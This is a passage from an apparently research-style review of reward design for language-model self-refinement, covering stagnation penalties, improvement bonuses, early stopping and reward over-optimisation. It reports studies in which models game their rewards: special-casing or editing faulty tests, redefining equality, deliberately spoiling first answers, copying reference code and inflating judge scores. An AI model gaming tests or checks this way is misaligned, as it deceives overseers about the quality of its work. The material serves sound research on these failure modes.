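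When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues asked the resist-only model whether it was sure of its answers, its accuracy barely changed, from 43.9 to 43.5 percent. But the original model's accuracy was 73.1 percent before the question, so the resist-only model was stable partly because it kept wrong answers. Its accuracy also varied widely between training runs. The model trained on a mix of resisting and accepting persuasion went from 73.2 to 73.4 percent. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad arguments, the resist-only models rejected too many good ones, while training on the mix raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9 to 63.9 percent. This is indirect evidence about decline penalties, since the models were trained on preferred replies instead of being rewarded for each revision, but resist-only training creates a similar one-sided incentive.

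A reward for revision can also make doing nothing the safe choice. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Han, Di and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest reward for repairing a wrong answer. It gives a mild penalty for a failed repair, a larger one for needlessly revising a right answer, and the largest for breaking a right answer. A model that judges its answer correct can stop without revising, which leaves its reward unchanged. By contrast, ReflexiCoder requires the model to revise a failing program and applies the full stagnation penalty if the score doesn't change.

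Han and colleagues found that in existing reasoning models, more than 90 percent of revisions left a right answer right or a wrong answer wrong. If most repairs fail, even a mild penalty for failure gives the model a reason to leave wrong answers alone. Their method tries to prevent this by first rewarding the model for judging its answers correctly, then training it to revise them. With both stages, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 48.0 percent on eight reasoning benchmarks, compared with 46.6 percent after ordinary GRPO. That comparison covers the whole method, including the example texts used before reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether the heavy penalty for breaking a right answer helped.

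## Do these terms make a model stop refining too early?

ReflexiCoder's reward strongly favors stopping after one revision, and the trained model nearly always does. Most of this incentive comes from the efficiency term. The stagnation penalty adds to it in some runs, although Jiang and colleagues introduced that penalty partly to keep the model from stopping early. It is hard to estimate how many correct answers the model misses by stopping there, because they did not test what happens when it has to continue.

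### The same count on easy and hard problems

The instructions allow up to four revisions, but the trained model made exactly one on all 164 HumanEval problems and on 1,139 of the 1,140 BigCodeBench problems, and none on the remaining problem. Jiang and colleagues call this disciplined and say the model writes a correct program and then tidies it once.

That description fits HumanEval, where 95.73 percent of the final programs were correct. On BigCodeBench, 36.84 percent were correct, so the model stopped with a failing program on about 720 problems, nearly always with three revisions left. In a run with only one revision, the model reported no bug, unless it fixed one and then ignored the instruction to reflect again.

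The model may have learned to revise once whatever the problem, despite the efficiency term, or it may examine each program and miss the faults. Either way, it would revise once on nearly every problem. In Jiang and colleagues' published example, the model fixed a bug and then revised again, so it doesn't always stop after one revision, but one run can't show how often it continues.

The labels in the model's reflections would help separate these explanations. If the model reports bugs more often in failing programs than in correct ones, it is judging them to some extent. A stronger test would put an obvious bug into the first program and let the model continue. A model that looks for bugs would report it, fix it and reflect again, while a model with a fixed habit would tidy the program and stop. Revision counts from LiveCodeBench and CodeForces would also be useful, because the paper gives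 them only for HumanEval and BigCodeBench.

The reward counts revisions, not tokens, so the model could also have moved its checking into the reasoning before the first program, but the token counts don't support this. On BigCodeBench, the trained model's reasoning averaged 1,842 tokens with the instructions to reflect and 2,866 without them. The original Qwen3-8B used 4,592.

### What a second revision earns

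The published formula shows what the model gains or loses by revising again. The table gives the total reward, starting from a run that has already made one revision without changing the score.

| Program so far | Stop now | Program passes after a second revision | Program fails after a second revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 2.51 | 2.01 | −0.13 |
| Failing every test | 0.75 | 3.02 | 0.75 |

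When a program fails every test, a second failed revision does not lower the reward further, because the average improvement signal stays at −1. But a second revision of a correct program lowers the reward by 0.50 even if the program stays correct, because the efficiency term divides its reward for success by the number of revisions.

The model has to decide without knowing whether its program is correct. Suppose it believes the program is correct with probability p, has a 20 percent chance of repairing a failing one, and never breaks a correct one. Another revision raises the average reward when

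(1 − p) · 0.2 · 2.27 > p · 0.50

which holds for p below about 0.48. The model should therefore stop once it is about 48 percent sure that its program is right. If it is 60 percent sure, another revision would raise the chance of a correct final program from 60 to 68 percent but lower the average reward from 1.81 to 1.69. A reward for final correctness alone would favour revising again in both cases.

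The threshold depends on how well the model repairs its own programs. It falls from 48 to 31 percent if the chance of repair is 10 percent, and rises to 69 percent if the chance is 50 percent. A 5 percent risk of breaking a correct program lowers the original 48 percent to 43 percent. The calculation covers only the next revision, but planning further ahead changes the threshold little. Even if the model could recognise a successful repair and stop there, having all four revisions available would raise the threshold only to about 53 percent.

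Revising a correct program lowers the reward most at the second revision. A third revision lowers it by another 0.17 and a fourth by another 0.08. Early in training, when the model rarely repairs anything, stopping after one revision is usually better. Once every run in a group stops there, GRPO has no runs with more revisions for comparison, so the model can't learn that further revisions have become worthwhile. Behaviour collapse sustains itself in a similar way.

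The stagnation penalty matters most after a partial repair. Suppose the first revision raises the share of tests passed from 0.4 to 0.7. Stopping then gives a reward of 1.55. A second revision gives 2.85 if it fixes everything and 1.27 if it changes nothing. Trying again therefore raises the expected reward only if the chance of success is above about 17 percent, even when the program is known to be wrong. About half of the 0.27 loss from an unsuccessful second revision comes from the stagnation penalty, and the other half comes from averaging the earlier bonus over two revisions.

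This account is inferred from the formula, and the experiments don't test it directly. Jiang and colleagues trained a version without the efficiency term but report no revision counts for it. If that version revised more often on hard problems, the efficiency term would be the likely cause of stopping too early.

### When every failed attempt costs something

A stagnation penalty applies only to revisions the model makes, so if penalties are summed rather than averaged, the model can avoid them by stopping. Suppose a correct final answer earns 1 point and each revision that fails to correct a wrong answer subtracts 0.25. With a 20 percent chance of repair, one more attempt gains 0.2 points on average and loses 0.8 · 0.25 = 0.2, so it breaks even. If the chance is lower, the model scores higher on average by submitting an answer it knows is wrong. A penalty of 1 point raises the break-even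 chance to 50 percent. The model would stop earliest on the hardest problems, where repair is least likely.

Reinforcement-learning researchers know this effect from other tasks. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that learn to imitate an expert. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given step came from the expert, and the agent gets more reward for steps that look like the expert's. The agent gets no reward after the episode ends. One common reward, log D, is never positive, so ending the episode early can be the best way to limit the loss. Another, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so the agent can gain by prolonging the episode.

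In one example, the expert reaches a goal in two steps. An agent with the positive reward could go back after the first step and repeat it, earning that step's reward twice. With a discount factor of 0.99, this loop reduces the total reward only if the first step earns less than about 2 percent of what the last step earns. A fully trained discriminator would give the two steps about 0.30 and 0.48, so the agent would earn more by looping.

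Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call these two effects termination bias and survival bias, and tested both in small grid worlds. Where reaching the goal was the only way to end an episode, a constant negative reward taught the agent to reach it without any information about the expert. The same kind of reward failed where the episode could also end in other ways. In one such grid world, the agent had to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ended the episode whether or not the red one was open.

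A model that decides when to stop revising is in a similar position, since it can end the run with a wrong answer. Kostrikov and colleagues try to remove the bias by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends. Jena and colleagues object that this reward may not distinguish a successful ending from a failed one, and their own agents trained this way did poorly in the rooms with several endings. Self-refinement usually has a reward for final correctness, which does distinguish them. Whether that reward is large enough to prevent stopping too early depends on the penalties expected on the way to a correct answer.

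The balance can also change during training. Kostrikov and colleagues describe a reward that could be positive or negative but was mostly negative at first, because the discriminator easily distinguished an untrained agent from the expert. Agents often learned to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. Similarly, if most early revisions fail in self-refinement, the model could learn to stop before it learns to repair its answers.

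Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, also report informally that penalties made a language model overcautious. They trained a half-billion-parameter model to write social media posts. Penalties for repetition, copying and other faults could total −0.85, while positive rewards were typically between 0.1 and 0.8. The model fell back on copying simple text, such as an article's title and link. They cut the penalties by 60 to 75 percent and advise keeping the largest possible total penalty below half of the typical positive reward. They did not run a controlled comparison, and the task involved no revision, so this only weakly supports the argument about stopping.

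### Smaller rewards for late success, and penalties for repetition

A designer can encourage efficiency without penalizing failed attempts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained models on mathematics problems with up to five attempts each. After a wrong answer, the prompt asked the model to try again. The run ended at the first correct answer, and the reward was 0.5 if that came on the first attempt, 0.25 on the second and about 0.03 on the fifth, so even a late success was rewarded more than no success.

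Compared with a constant reward for success, this schedule reduced the average number of actions per problem by about 10 percent, while success rates stayed similar. However, the model couldn't choose to stop with a wrong answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the smaller rewards would make a model give up. ReflexiCoder's efficiency term also gives less reward for late success, but its model has to decide for itself whether to continue, so it can lose reward by checking a correct program again. That couldn't happen in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where runs ended as soon as an answer was correct.

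Liu and colleagues added a penalty for repeating answers:

penalty = λ · (1 − E/T)

where T is the number of attempts, E is the number of different answers among them, and λ sets the strength. Five identical wrong answers cost 0.8λ, while five different wrong answers cost nothing. A stagnation penalty based on scores would treat these two runs alike, although only the second shows the model trying something new.

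They had found that ordinary training on single answers makes models repeat themselves. Such a model gave the same wrong answer five times in about 70 percent of the problems it failed. With training over five attempts, Qwen2.5-3B's success rate within five attempts rose from 79.7 to 88.5 percent on the mathematics set. In the experiment with the repetition penalty, the share of different answers rose from 80 to over 90 percent during training. They don't compare this with a run without the penalty, so the rise may come from practice with several attempts.

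A repetition penalty is safe here because a request to try again always means the last answer was wrong. Without feedback, the same term would penalize a model for keeping a correct answer and encourage it to replace that answer.

Besides stopping too early, a model can keep working without making progress. Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*. They trained small models to imitate GPT-4.1 on mathematics and web research, and measured how similar each step was to the earlier step it most resembled. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity reached almost 0.9 in some of the small models, which kept issuing nearly the same search after it had failed.

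Cao and colleagues' penalty depends on how much more the small model repeats itself than GPT-4.1 does on the same task, so it allows for tasks where some repetition is normal. A separate part of the training objective responds to wrong final answers. They report less repetition and higher success rates in models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. This method and Liu and colleagues' method both define stagnation by what the model does, so neither repetition penalty discourages a new attempt merely because it might fail.

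### Paying for a revision only when it helps

*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the model decide whether to refine at all. Its method, PASR, trains the model to mark passages in its reasoning where it corrects or improves earlier steps. The model then gives a single answer, which a language model scores from 0 to 1. Training compares this score with the average for several answers written without refinement. The refinement reward is +1 if the score is clearly above that average, −1 if clearly below, and −0.5 if about the same.

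The −0.5 is a kind of stagnation penalty, and it can also discourage attempts on hard questions. Suppose the model normally gets a question wrong, and unrefined answers are exempt from this part of the reward. A successful refinement then gains 1 point for accuracy and 1 for the improvement, while a failed one loses 0.5. Refining raises the expected reward only if the chance of success is above 20 percent. The description of PASR suggests that unrefined answers do avoid the penalty, but the formula makes no exception for them. If the penalty does apply to them, the model can't escape it by declining to refine.

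To see whether the comparison mattered, Han and colleagues trained another version that rewarded any refinement, whatever its effect. The model exploited this by refining unnecessarily. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 56.2 on ten benchmarks with this version, compared with 61.7 with the full method and 55.9 before training. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, removing the comparison lowered the score from 75.0 to 53.0. Rewarding every revision is therefore a poor way to keep a model from stopping too early.

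They also report that, in a sample of 384 questions, PASR revised and corrected 235 of the 267 answers that the original model had got wrong, while leaving most right answers alone. That would raise accuracy on the sample from about 30 percent to about 90, but the benchmark averages rose by only 5.8 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 8.2 on Qwen3-8B. The chart's caption describes the number as the share of answers changed, which fits those gains better. On that reading, the model mostly revised answers that were wrong, but the number doesn't show how often it corrected them.

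### How much does stopping early cost?

Stopping after one revision does little harm if later revisions rarely help. When Kumar and colleagues had models give ten successive answers to each MATH problem, the SCoRe-trained model's accuracy levelled off soon after the second answer. Pair-SFT didn't improve after its second answer, and the original Gemini 1.5 Flash never did better than on its first. None of these models could choose to stop, so an incentive to finish early didn't cause the plateau.

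This suggests that a model may lose little by revising only once, but SCoRe trained for only one revision because of infrastructure limits. Kumar and colleagues suspect that with further revisions, the answers drift away from those seen in training. A model trained on longer sequences of revisions might keep improving.

The computation saved by stopping can also go into fresh attempts. Kumar and colleagues generated 32 solutions per problem and chose the most common final answer. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points when all the solutions were independent, and by 10.5 points when half were independent and the other half were single revisions of them.

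General-purpose reasoning models also rarely change their answers. They often reach an answer in the middle of their reasoning and then continue. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight of these models on five sets of mathematics problems, with 3,427 runs for each model. The researchers used another language model to find every answer in the reasoning, and human reviewers accepted 94 percent of a sample of 426. More than 90 percent of the reflections between one answer and the next left the answer unchanged. The share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2 percent.

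These shares are for single reflections, so they understate the value of reflection over a whole run. A run needs only one successful correction, and the model may then check the right answer several times. Over whole runs, reflection after the first answer raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and used 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the tokens.

The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where they spent more of their reasoning on reaching a first answer. These general-purpose models were not trained with ReflexiCoder's reward, so revision can be poorly matched to difficulty without it. This weakens the case that the reward causes ReflexiCoder's constant count, although the general-purpose models do at least vary how often they reflect.

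Training on reflections can help even when the reflections don't change the answer. Kang and colleagues cut example solutions off at six different points, from after the first answer to after the sixth, and trained models on each version with the same total number of tokens. Models trained on the longest examples scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later corrections for 0.3. Most of ReflexiCoder's improvement over Qwen3-8B also appears when it writes a single program. A model could therefore benefit from training on revisions and still lose little by revising only once afterwards.

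## What happens when the score being improved is itself imperfect?

The incentives described so far arise even with a perfect verifier, but real verifiers make mistakes. Tests may miss a bug or contain a wrong expected value, and a language model judge may favour long answers. Training then raises the score partly by improving the answers and partly by exploiting the mistakes. Improvement bonuses and stagnation penalties add further problems because they depend on small differences between scores and on whether an answer has reached the maximum.

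### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a model can push an imperfect score before true quality falls. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. The gold model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to predict those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

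They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. With both methods the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. Taking d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, they fitted the gain in gold score, R, with two formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

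reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. A larger β makes the peak earlier and lower. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning worked like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance.

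Simple random error can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Picking high proxy scores then picks partly for luck, and each extra point of proxy score brings only

Var(true score) / [Var(true score) + Var(noise)]

points of true score on average. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real, but more optimisation still never makes the answers worse. The fall that Gao and colleagues observed needs some other kind of error, such as an unusual style of answer that the proxy badly overrates.

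More recent work has asked how the limit depends on the data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain in true score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. A small K prevents the model from concentrating on the best answers. A small M limits what anyone can know about which answers are best, however far the model moves. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings little benefit and risks over-optimisation.

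Adding data raises the limit slowly because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit by a factor of only √2, about 1.41. The formula fitted the measurements closely, but Aouad and colleagues tested it with best-of-n sampling and reweighting of the original model's answers, not with full reinforcement learning.

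In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusal. A much larger model then compared the answers with those from before reinforcement learning. It classed 42.6 percent of the smallest model's answers as reward hacking, against 18.3 percent for the largest. Even so, 54.9 percent of the largest model's answers were worse than before.

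When the reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer, that last figure fell to 26.4 percent and average quality rose slightly. The first reward was deliberately crude and no humans rated the answers, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary training. They do suggest that a larger model won't make up for a bad reward.

### Noise in the difference between two scores

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) warns that using models to score each reasoning step may lead to severe reward hacking during reinforcement learning, because these scores are noisier than those for complete solutions. An improvement bonus has a related weakness because it subtracts one uncertain score from another.

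Suppose a judge's score equals the true quality plus an independent random error with variance v. The change in score, r1 − r0, contains both errors, so its error variance is 2v. Multiplying the change by 10, as the bonus in SCoRe does, multiplies the variance by 100:

Var[10(e1 − e0)] = 100 · 2v = 200v

The standard deviation of the bonus's error would then be about 14 times that of a single score's error. Kumar and colleagues mostly avoided this problem because their checkers compared answers with known solutions or ran tests. The error would matter if someone used the same bonus with a language model as the judge.

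The multiplier enlarges noise and real improvements by the same factor, so it does not make the bonus less informative, but it does let the noise in the bonus overwhelm the other terms in the reward. The subtraction does more lasting damage because two answers in the same run are usually of similar quality. Subtracting one score from the other therefore removes most of the real variation and leaves twice the noise.

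In the table below, true quality varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.05. The last two columns give the share of the variance that reflects real differences in quality.

| Correlation between the true quality of the two answers | Final score | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 89% |
| 0.9 | 94% | 62% |
| 0.99 | 94% | 14% |

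A model that has begun to make only small edits is in the bottom row. A bonus meant to prevent behaviour collapse therefore turns into noise as the collapse sets in.

Subtracting one score from the other can also help, because it cancels any error they share. If a judge underrates every answer on some topic by the same amount, the change in score is unaffected. The change is a cleaner signal than the final score when the judge's errors on the two answers are more closely correlated than the answers' true quality.

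Independent errors in the judge's scores mostly slow learning, since they average out over many runs. Systematic errors are more dangerous because training can reinforce them. If the first answer shares credit for the bonus, the model gains by writing a first answer that the judge underrates and a revision that it overrates. For example, if the judge gives higher scores to answers with headings, the model could leave them out of the first answer and add them in the revision. It would earn a bonus much as if it had deliberately made the first answer worse, even though the true quality stayed the same.

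Noise also disables the stagnation penalty. Suppose the reward treats two scores as equal when they differ by less than 0.0001. If the judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, two scores for the same answer will be that close only about once in 900 times. Under ReflexiCoder's formula, the improvement signal for an unchanged answer would then average about 0 instead of −1. Individual signals would have an average magnitude of 0.46, so the model would receive sizeable bonuses and penalties at random.

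A trivial edit is therefore enough to avoid the penalty, as long as the judge scores the new version afresh. A fixed set of tests doesn't have this problem, because renaming a variable leaves the result the same. A judge that gives whole-number ratings from 1 to 10 doesn't have it either, since it will often repeat a rating. A noisy judge with a fine scale also removes the small reward for keeping a perfect answer, because even a perfect answer will rarely get the maximum score twice.

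### A maximum that no correct answer can reach

The stagnation penalty makes sense only if an answer that scores below the maximum still needs work, which may not be true when even one test is wrong. If one of 20 tests expects the wrong output, a correct program passes the other 19, scores 0.95 and cannot score higher while it remains correct. The table applies ReflexiCoder's formula to three possible revisions.

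| Revision of the correct program | Scores | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it unchanged | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Breaks one more test | 0.95, 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Special-cases the wrong test | 0.95, 1 | 2.67 |

Special-casing, in which the program recognises a test's input and returns the expected output, earns 1.92 points more than leaving the correct program alone. Of that difference, 1.5 points come from the rewards for passing every test, so an ordinary pass-or-fail reward would create the same incentive.

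The stagnation penalty adds 0.25 points to the incentive to change the program. It also makes slightly damaging a correct program score higher than leaving it unchanged, as it does with a failing program.

ReflexiCoder can't read its tests, so it could match a wrong expected value only by a lucky guess, which training would then reinforce. Many coding assistants can read theirs. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) examines what such models do when the tests are wrong. It takes tasks from LiveCodeBench and from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, and uses a language model to alter the tests so that they contradict the written task. The "one-off" version has one wrong expected value, while the tests in the "conflicting" version require two incompatible results.

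The models were instructed to follow the written task, to stop and explain if a test was faulty, and not to modify the tests. Any model whose program passed had therefore broken the instructions. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues also removed altered tasks whose tests the original, correct repair could still pass.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. On the shorter LiveCodeBench problems, it passed only 2.9 percent of the one-off tasks. Some models edited the tests despite the instruction. Others wrote special cases for the tests, redefined what "equal" meant in the program, or counted the calls to a function so that it could give different results for the same input. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly used special cases.

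The experiment tested finished models from 2025 without rewarding or penalising them, so the figures can't show what models would learn from a stagnation penalty. Two comparisons are still relevant. In the first, allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33 to 38 percent. It also raised honest success on the original tasks from 80 to 83 percent.

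In the other comparison, the models could submit a request for human help, which ended the run at once. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49 to 12 percent, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. A stagnation penalty creates the opposite incentive, because it lowers the model's reward when it leaves a score below the maximum, even if the test is wrong.

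Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped the models from editing them, but the models could still write special cases to pass them.

### Rising scores without any training

A flawed score can mislead self-refinement even if nobody trains the model on it. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model revise college application essays. A second copy of the same model graded each draft from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, which the first copy used to write the next draft. The model revised each of 23 human-written essays five times in each of four settings, which varied how many earlier rounds each copy could see. This produced 92 series of drafts from GPT-3.5 and 92 from GPT-4.

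Three people graded each draft with the same rubric the model judge used. All had a background in the humanities, and none saw two drafts from the same series. With GPT-3.5, the human and judge scores began at about the same level. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell on the last revision. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both sets of scores kept rising. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one revision or got worse.

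Pan and colleagues also asked a fresh copy of the model to grade each draft without seeing the conversation. Its scores stayed close to the human ones, so using a language model as the judge does not alone explain the inflation. The inflation was clear when author and judge could see the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. The researchers suspect that shared context leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way.

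GPT-4's scores were also too high, but the effect was weaker, and human ratings of its later drafts rose. The study covers only 23 essays and two models from 2023, so it can't show how large the effect is in current models. But if the judge used in training reads the earlier drafts before it scores a revision, an improvement bonus could reward changes that human readers don't consider improvements.

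Gallego (2025), in *Specification Self-Correction*, studied a related problem by planting a flaw in the grading instructions. Five models wrote short pieces to a rubric that included a fragment of code assigning the maximum score to any text containing a certain word. On average, 59 percent of the first responses contained the word. Two coding agents were given a similar planted instruction, to end everything they wrote with a question. They followed it in 69 percent of cases, though each was tested on only eight tasks. Some of this may be obedience, since the models could read the planted text and had no clear reason to ignore it.

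The models saw the flaw at the start and did not have to find it through revision, so this does not replicate the essay experiment. Gallego also describes a closer parallel by McKee-Reid and colleagues in 2024. They found that repeated reflection within one conversation, again without training, let models discover rare exploits they would not have found in a single attempt.

### Hacks of other added rewards

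Reward hacking is also common in training with several attempts or several reward terms. None of the three rewards below included an improvement bonus or a stagnation penalty, so they are evidence by analogy. Mehrab and colleagues' reward did include an improvement bonus, but their model spoiled its first answer, a tactic that doesn't depend on a flaw in the score.

In the nearest analogy, *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025), models were trained to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, over repeated attempts. After each attempt, the model saw whether the kernel worked and how fast it ran. An incorrect kernel earned 0, while a correct one earned 0.3 points plus its speed relative to a reference version in PyTorch, a standard software library. Each attempt also received part of the scores of later attempts, but training did not subtract the earlier score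 from the later one.

In early experiments, smaller models, such as one with 7 billion parameters, often copied the reference code instead of writing a kernel. The copy was correct and ran at the reference speed, so it earned 1.3 points. They also wrote faulty kernels with an instruction to run the reference code if the kernel failed. The 7-billion-parameter model also hacked the reward when training allowed only one attempt, so revision wasn't the cause.

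Baronio and colleagues explain that when a task is too hard, the copied programs may be the only ones in the group to earn reward. GRPO then reinforces them strongly. In a group of 16 with one copy and 15 failures, the copy gets the largest possible advantage, about 3.87.

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small rewards, but it also limits very large ones. Yao and colleagues ran a stress test that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took off 1 point for anything else. The hacking rate was 48 to 53 percent with GRPO and 67 to 68 percent with RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. They suggest that GRPO produced less hacking because its normalisation weakens extreme rewards.

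A stronger model with 32 billion parameters found a subtler shortcut, rewriting the easy operations and leaving the slow ones, which mattered most, in PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues responded by giving zero reward to any program that used forbidden PyTorch functions. They had also tried rewarding programs that merely compiled or ran, and the model learned to write kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct. Like an improvement bonus, that reward gave credit for progress short of a correct answer, but it depended on reaching a fixed milestone rather than on a change in score.

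Extra rewards for written criticism can fail in a similar way. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to compare two responses, criticise them and choose the better one. The judge earned one reward for the right choice and another when its criticisms matched those of human reviewers. After long training, it repeated identical criticisms, and its reward for criticism rose while its reward for correct choices fell. An earlier version of the criticism reward counted how many human criticisms the judge had covered, and the judge produced far too many criticisms. Wang and colleagues report these observations without figures.

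Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports results for a model that answers questions by searching for information. Its reward summed five terms: the correctness of the answer, how well the retrieved text supported it, and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and badly formed search commands. By step 1,000 of training, the reward had risen to about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers on questions outside the training set had fallen to 19.9 percent, from 26.8 percent at step 500.

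The run later collapsed into overlong outputs. Verma doubled the length limit, but the collapse returned, which suggests the reward was the cause, not the limit. This is one training run, so the exact figures may not generalise. Verma traces the failure to adding the reward terms together, which let the model earn points for good search behaviour even when its answer was wrong. Scaling those points by how correct the answer was stopped the hacking.

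ReflexiCoder's reward partly shares this structure, because it credits a rise in score even when the final program still fails. It also credits any part of that rise that comes from an error in the score.

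## Which reward designs remove these incentives, and what do they cost?

Several designs remove the incentive to make the first answer worse. Most reward a run that is correct throughout at least as much as one that corrects a mistake, which gives the model little incentive to learn to correct itself. In the published experiments, the most effective solution to this problem was to train the revision step alone first, then train on whole runs.

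### Counting gains from the question

If an improvement bonus measures gains from the question instead of the first answer, the gains add up to the final score. The table compares three rewards on five runs. The figures in brackets are group-relative advantages, treating the five runs as one group.

| Scores | Final answer only | ReflexiCoder | Final answer plus gains counted from the question |
|---|---|---|---|
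| 1, 1 | 1 (+0.50) | 2.51 (+0.31) | 2 (+0.50) |
| 0, 1 | 1 (+0.50) | 3.75 (+1.59) | 2 (+0.50) |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 (+0.50) | 2.02 (−0.19) | 2 (+0.50) |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 (+0.50) | 2.01 (−0.20) | 2 (+0.50) |
| 0, 0 | 0 (−2.00) | 0.75 (−1.51) | 0 (−2.00) |

Counting the bonus from the question removes all three bad incentives. A wrong first answer earns nothing extra, breaking a program and restoring it earns no more than leaving it alone, and another revision carries no penalty. But the last column is double the first, so the advantages are identical. The bonus therefore duplicates the final-answer reward, under which Kumar and colleagues saw behaviour collapse.

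The central trade-off is that rewarding (0, 1), a wrong first answer followed by a correct one, more than (1, 1), two correct answers, encourages both correction and a wrong first answer. Rewarding the two equally encourages neither.

A designer can also reduce these incentives without removing them. If ReflexiCoder's efficiency term used the final score rather than the gain from first program to last, a run that is correct throughout would earn 3.51 instead of 2.51, while a repaired run would still earn 3.75. Spoiling the first program would then raise the expected reward only if the model could repair it more than 92 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent under the current term. Because of the stagnation penalty, a revision that loses one test would still earn more than one that changes nothing.

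Discounting the gains goes further in the other direction. With a discount of γ for each revision, a run with one revision earns

r0 + γ(r1 − r0) = (1 − γ)r0 + γr1

At γ = 0.8, a run that is right throughout earns 1, a run repaired at the first revision earns 0.8, and a run that breaks a correct answer and restores it earns 0.84. Late repairs still earn something, so the reward doesn't encourage giving up. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward of this kind, based on the progress made in each turn, on models that question a simulated user, for example to guess what the user is thinking of. Discounting later progress raised the average score over eight tasks from 0.508 to 0.565 for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.466 to 0.527 for a 4-billion-parameter model. Questioning a user differs from revising an answer, though. In self-refinement, this reward would favour getting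 the first answer right even more strongly, which makes collapse more likely.

### Paying for the first answer separately

Another remedy keeps the bonus and adds a separate reward for the first answer. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ReCoder*, compared this with several alternatives. Their model looks at a picture of a chart and writes code to reproduce it. It then sees the chart its code drew, or an error message, and revises the code once. The reward for the run is

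R = r1 + γ·r0 + η·[r1 > r0]

where γ is the weight on the first answer and the bracket is 1 if the revision scores higher. The bonus is therefore a fixed amount for any improvement, with no decline or stagnation penalty.

The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter model. The scores, out of 100, measure how well the chart's type, layout, text and colours match the original. The last three columns are percentages. η is 0.1 where the reward includes the bonus, and γ is 0.5 where it includes the first answer.

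| Training | First answer | Revision | Improved | Made worse | Code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole runs, final score only | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 46.9 |
| Whole runs, with bonus | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Whole runs, with bonus and first answer | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 55.6 |
| Half single answers, half revisions | 82.7 | 83.4 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 63.0 |
| Revision only | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
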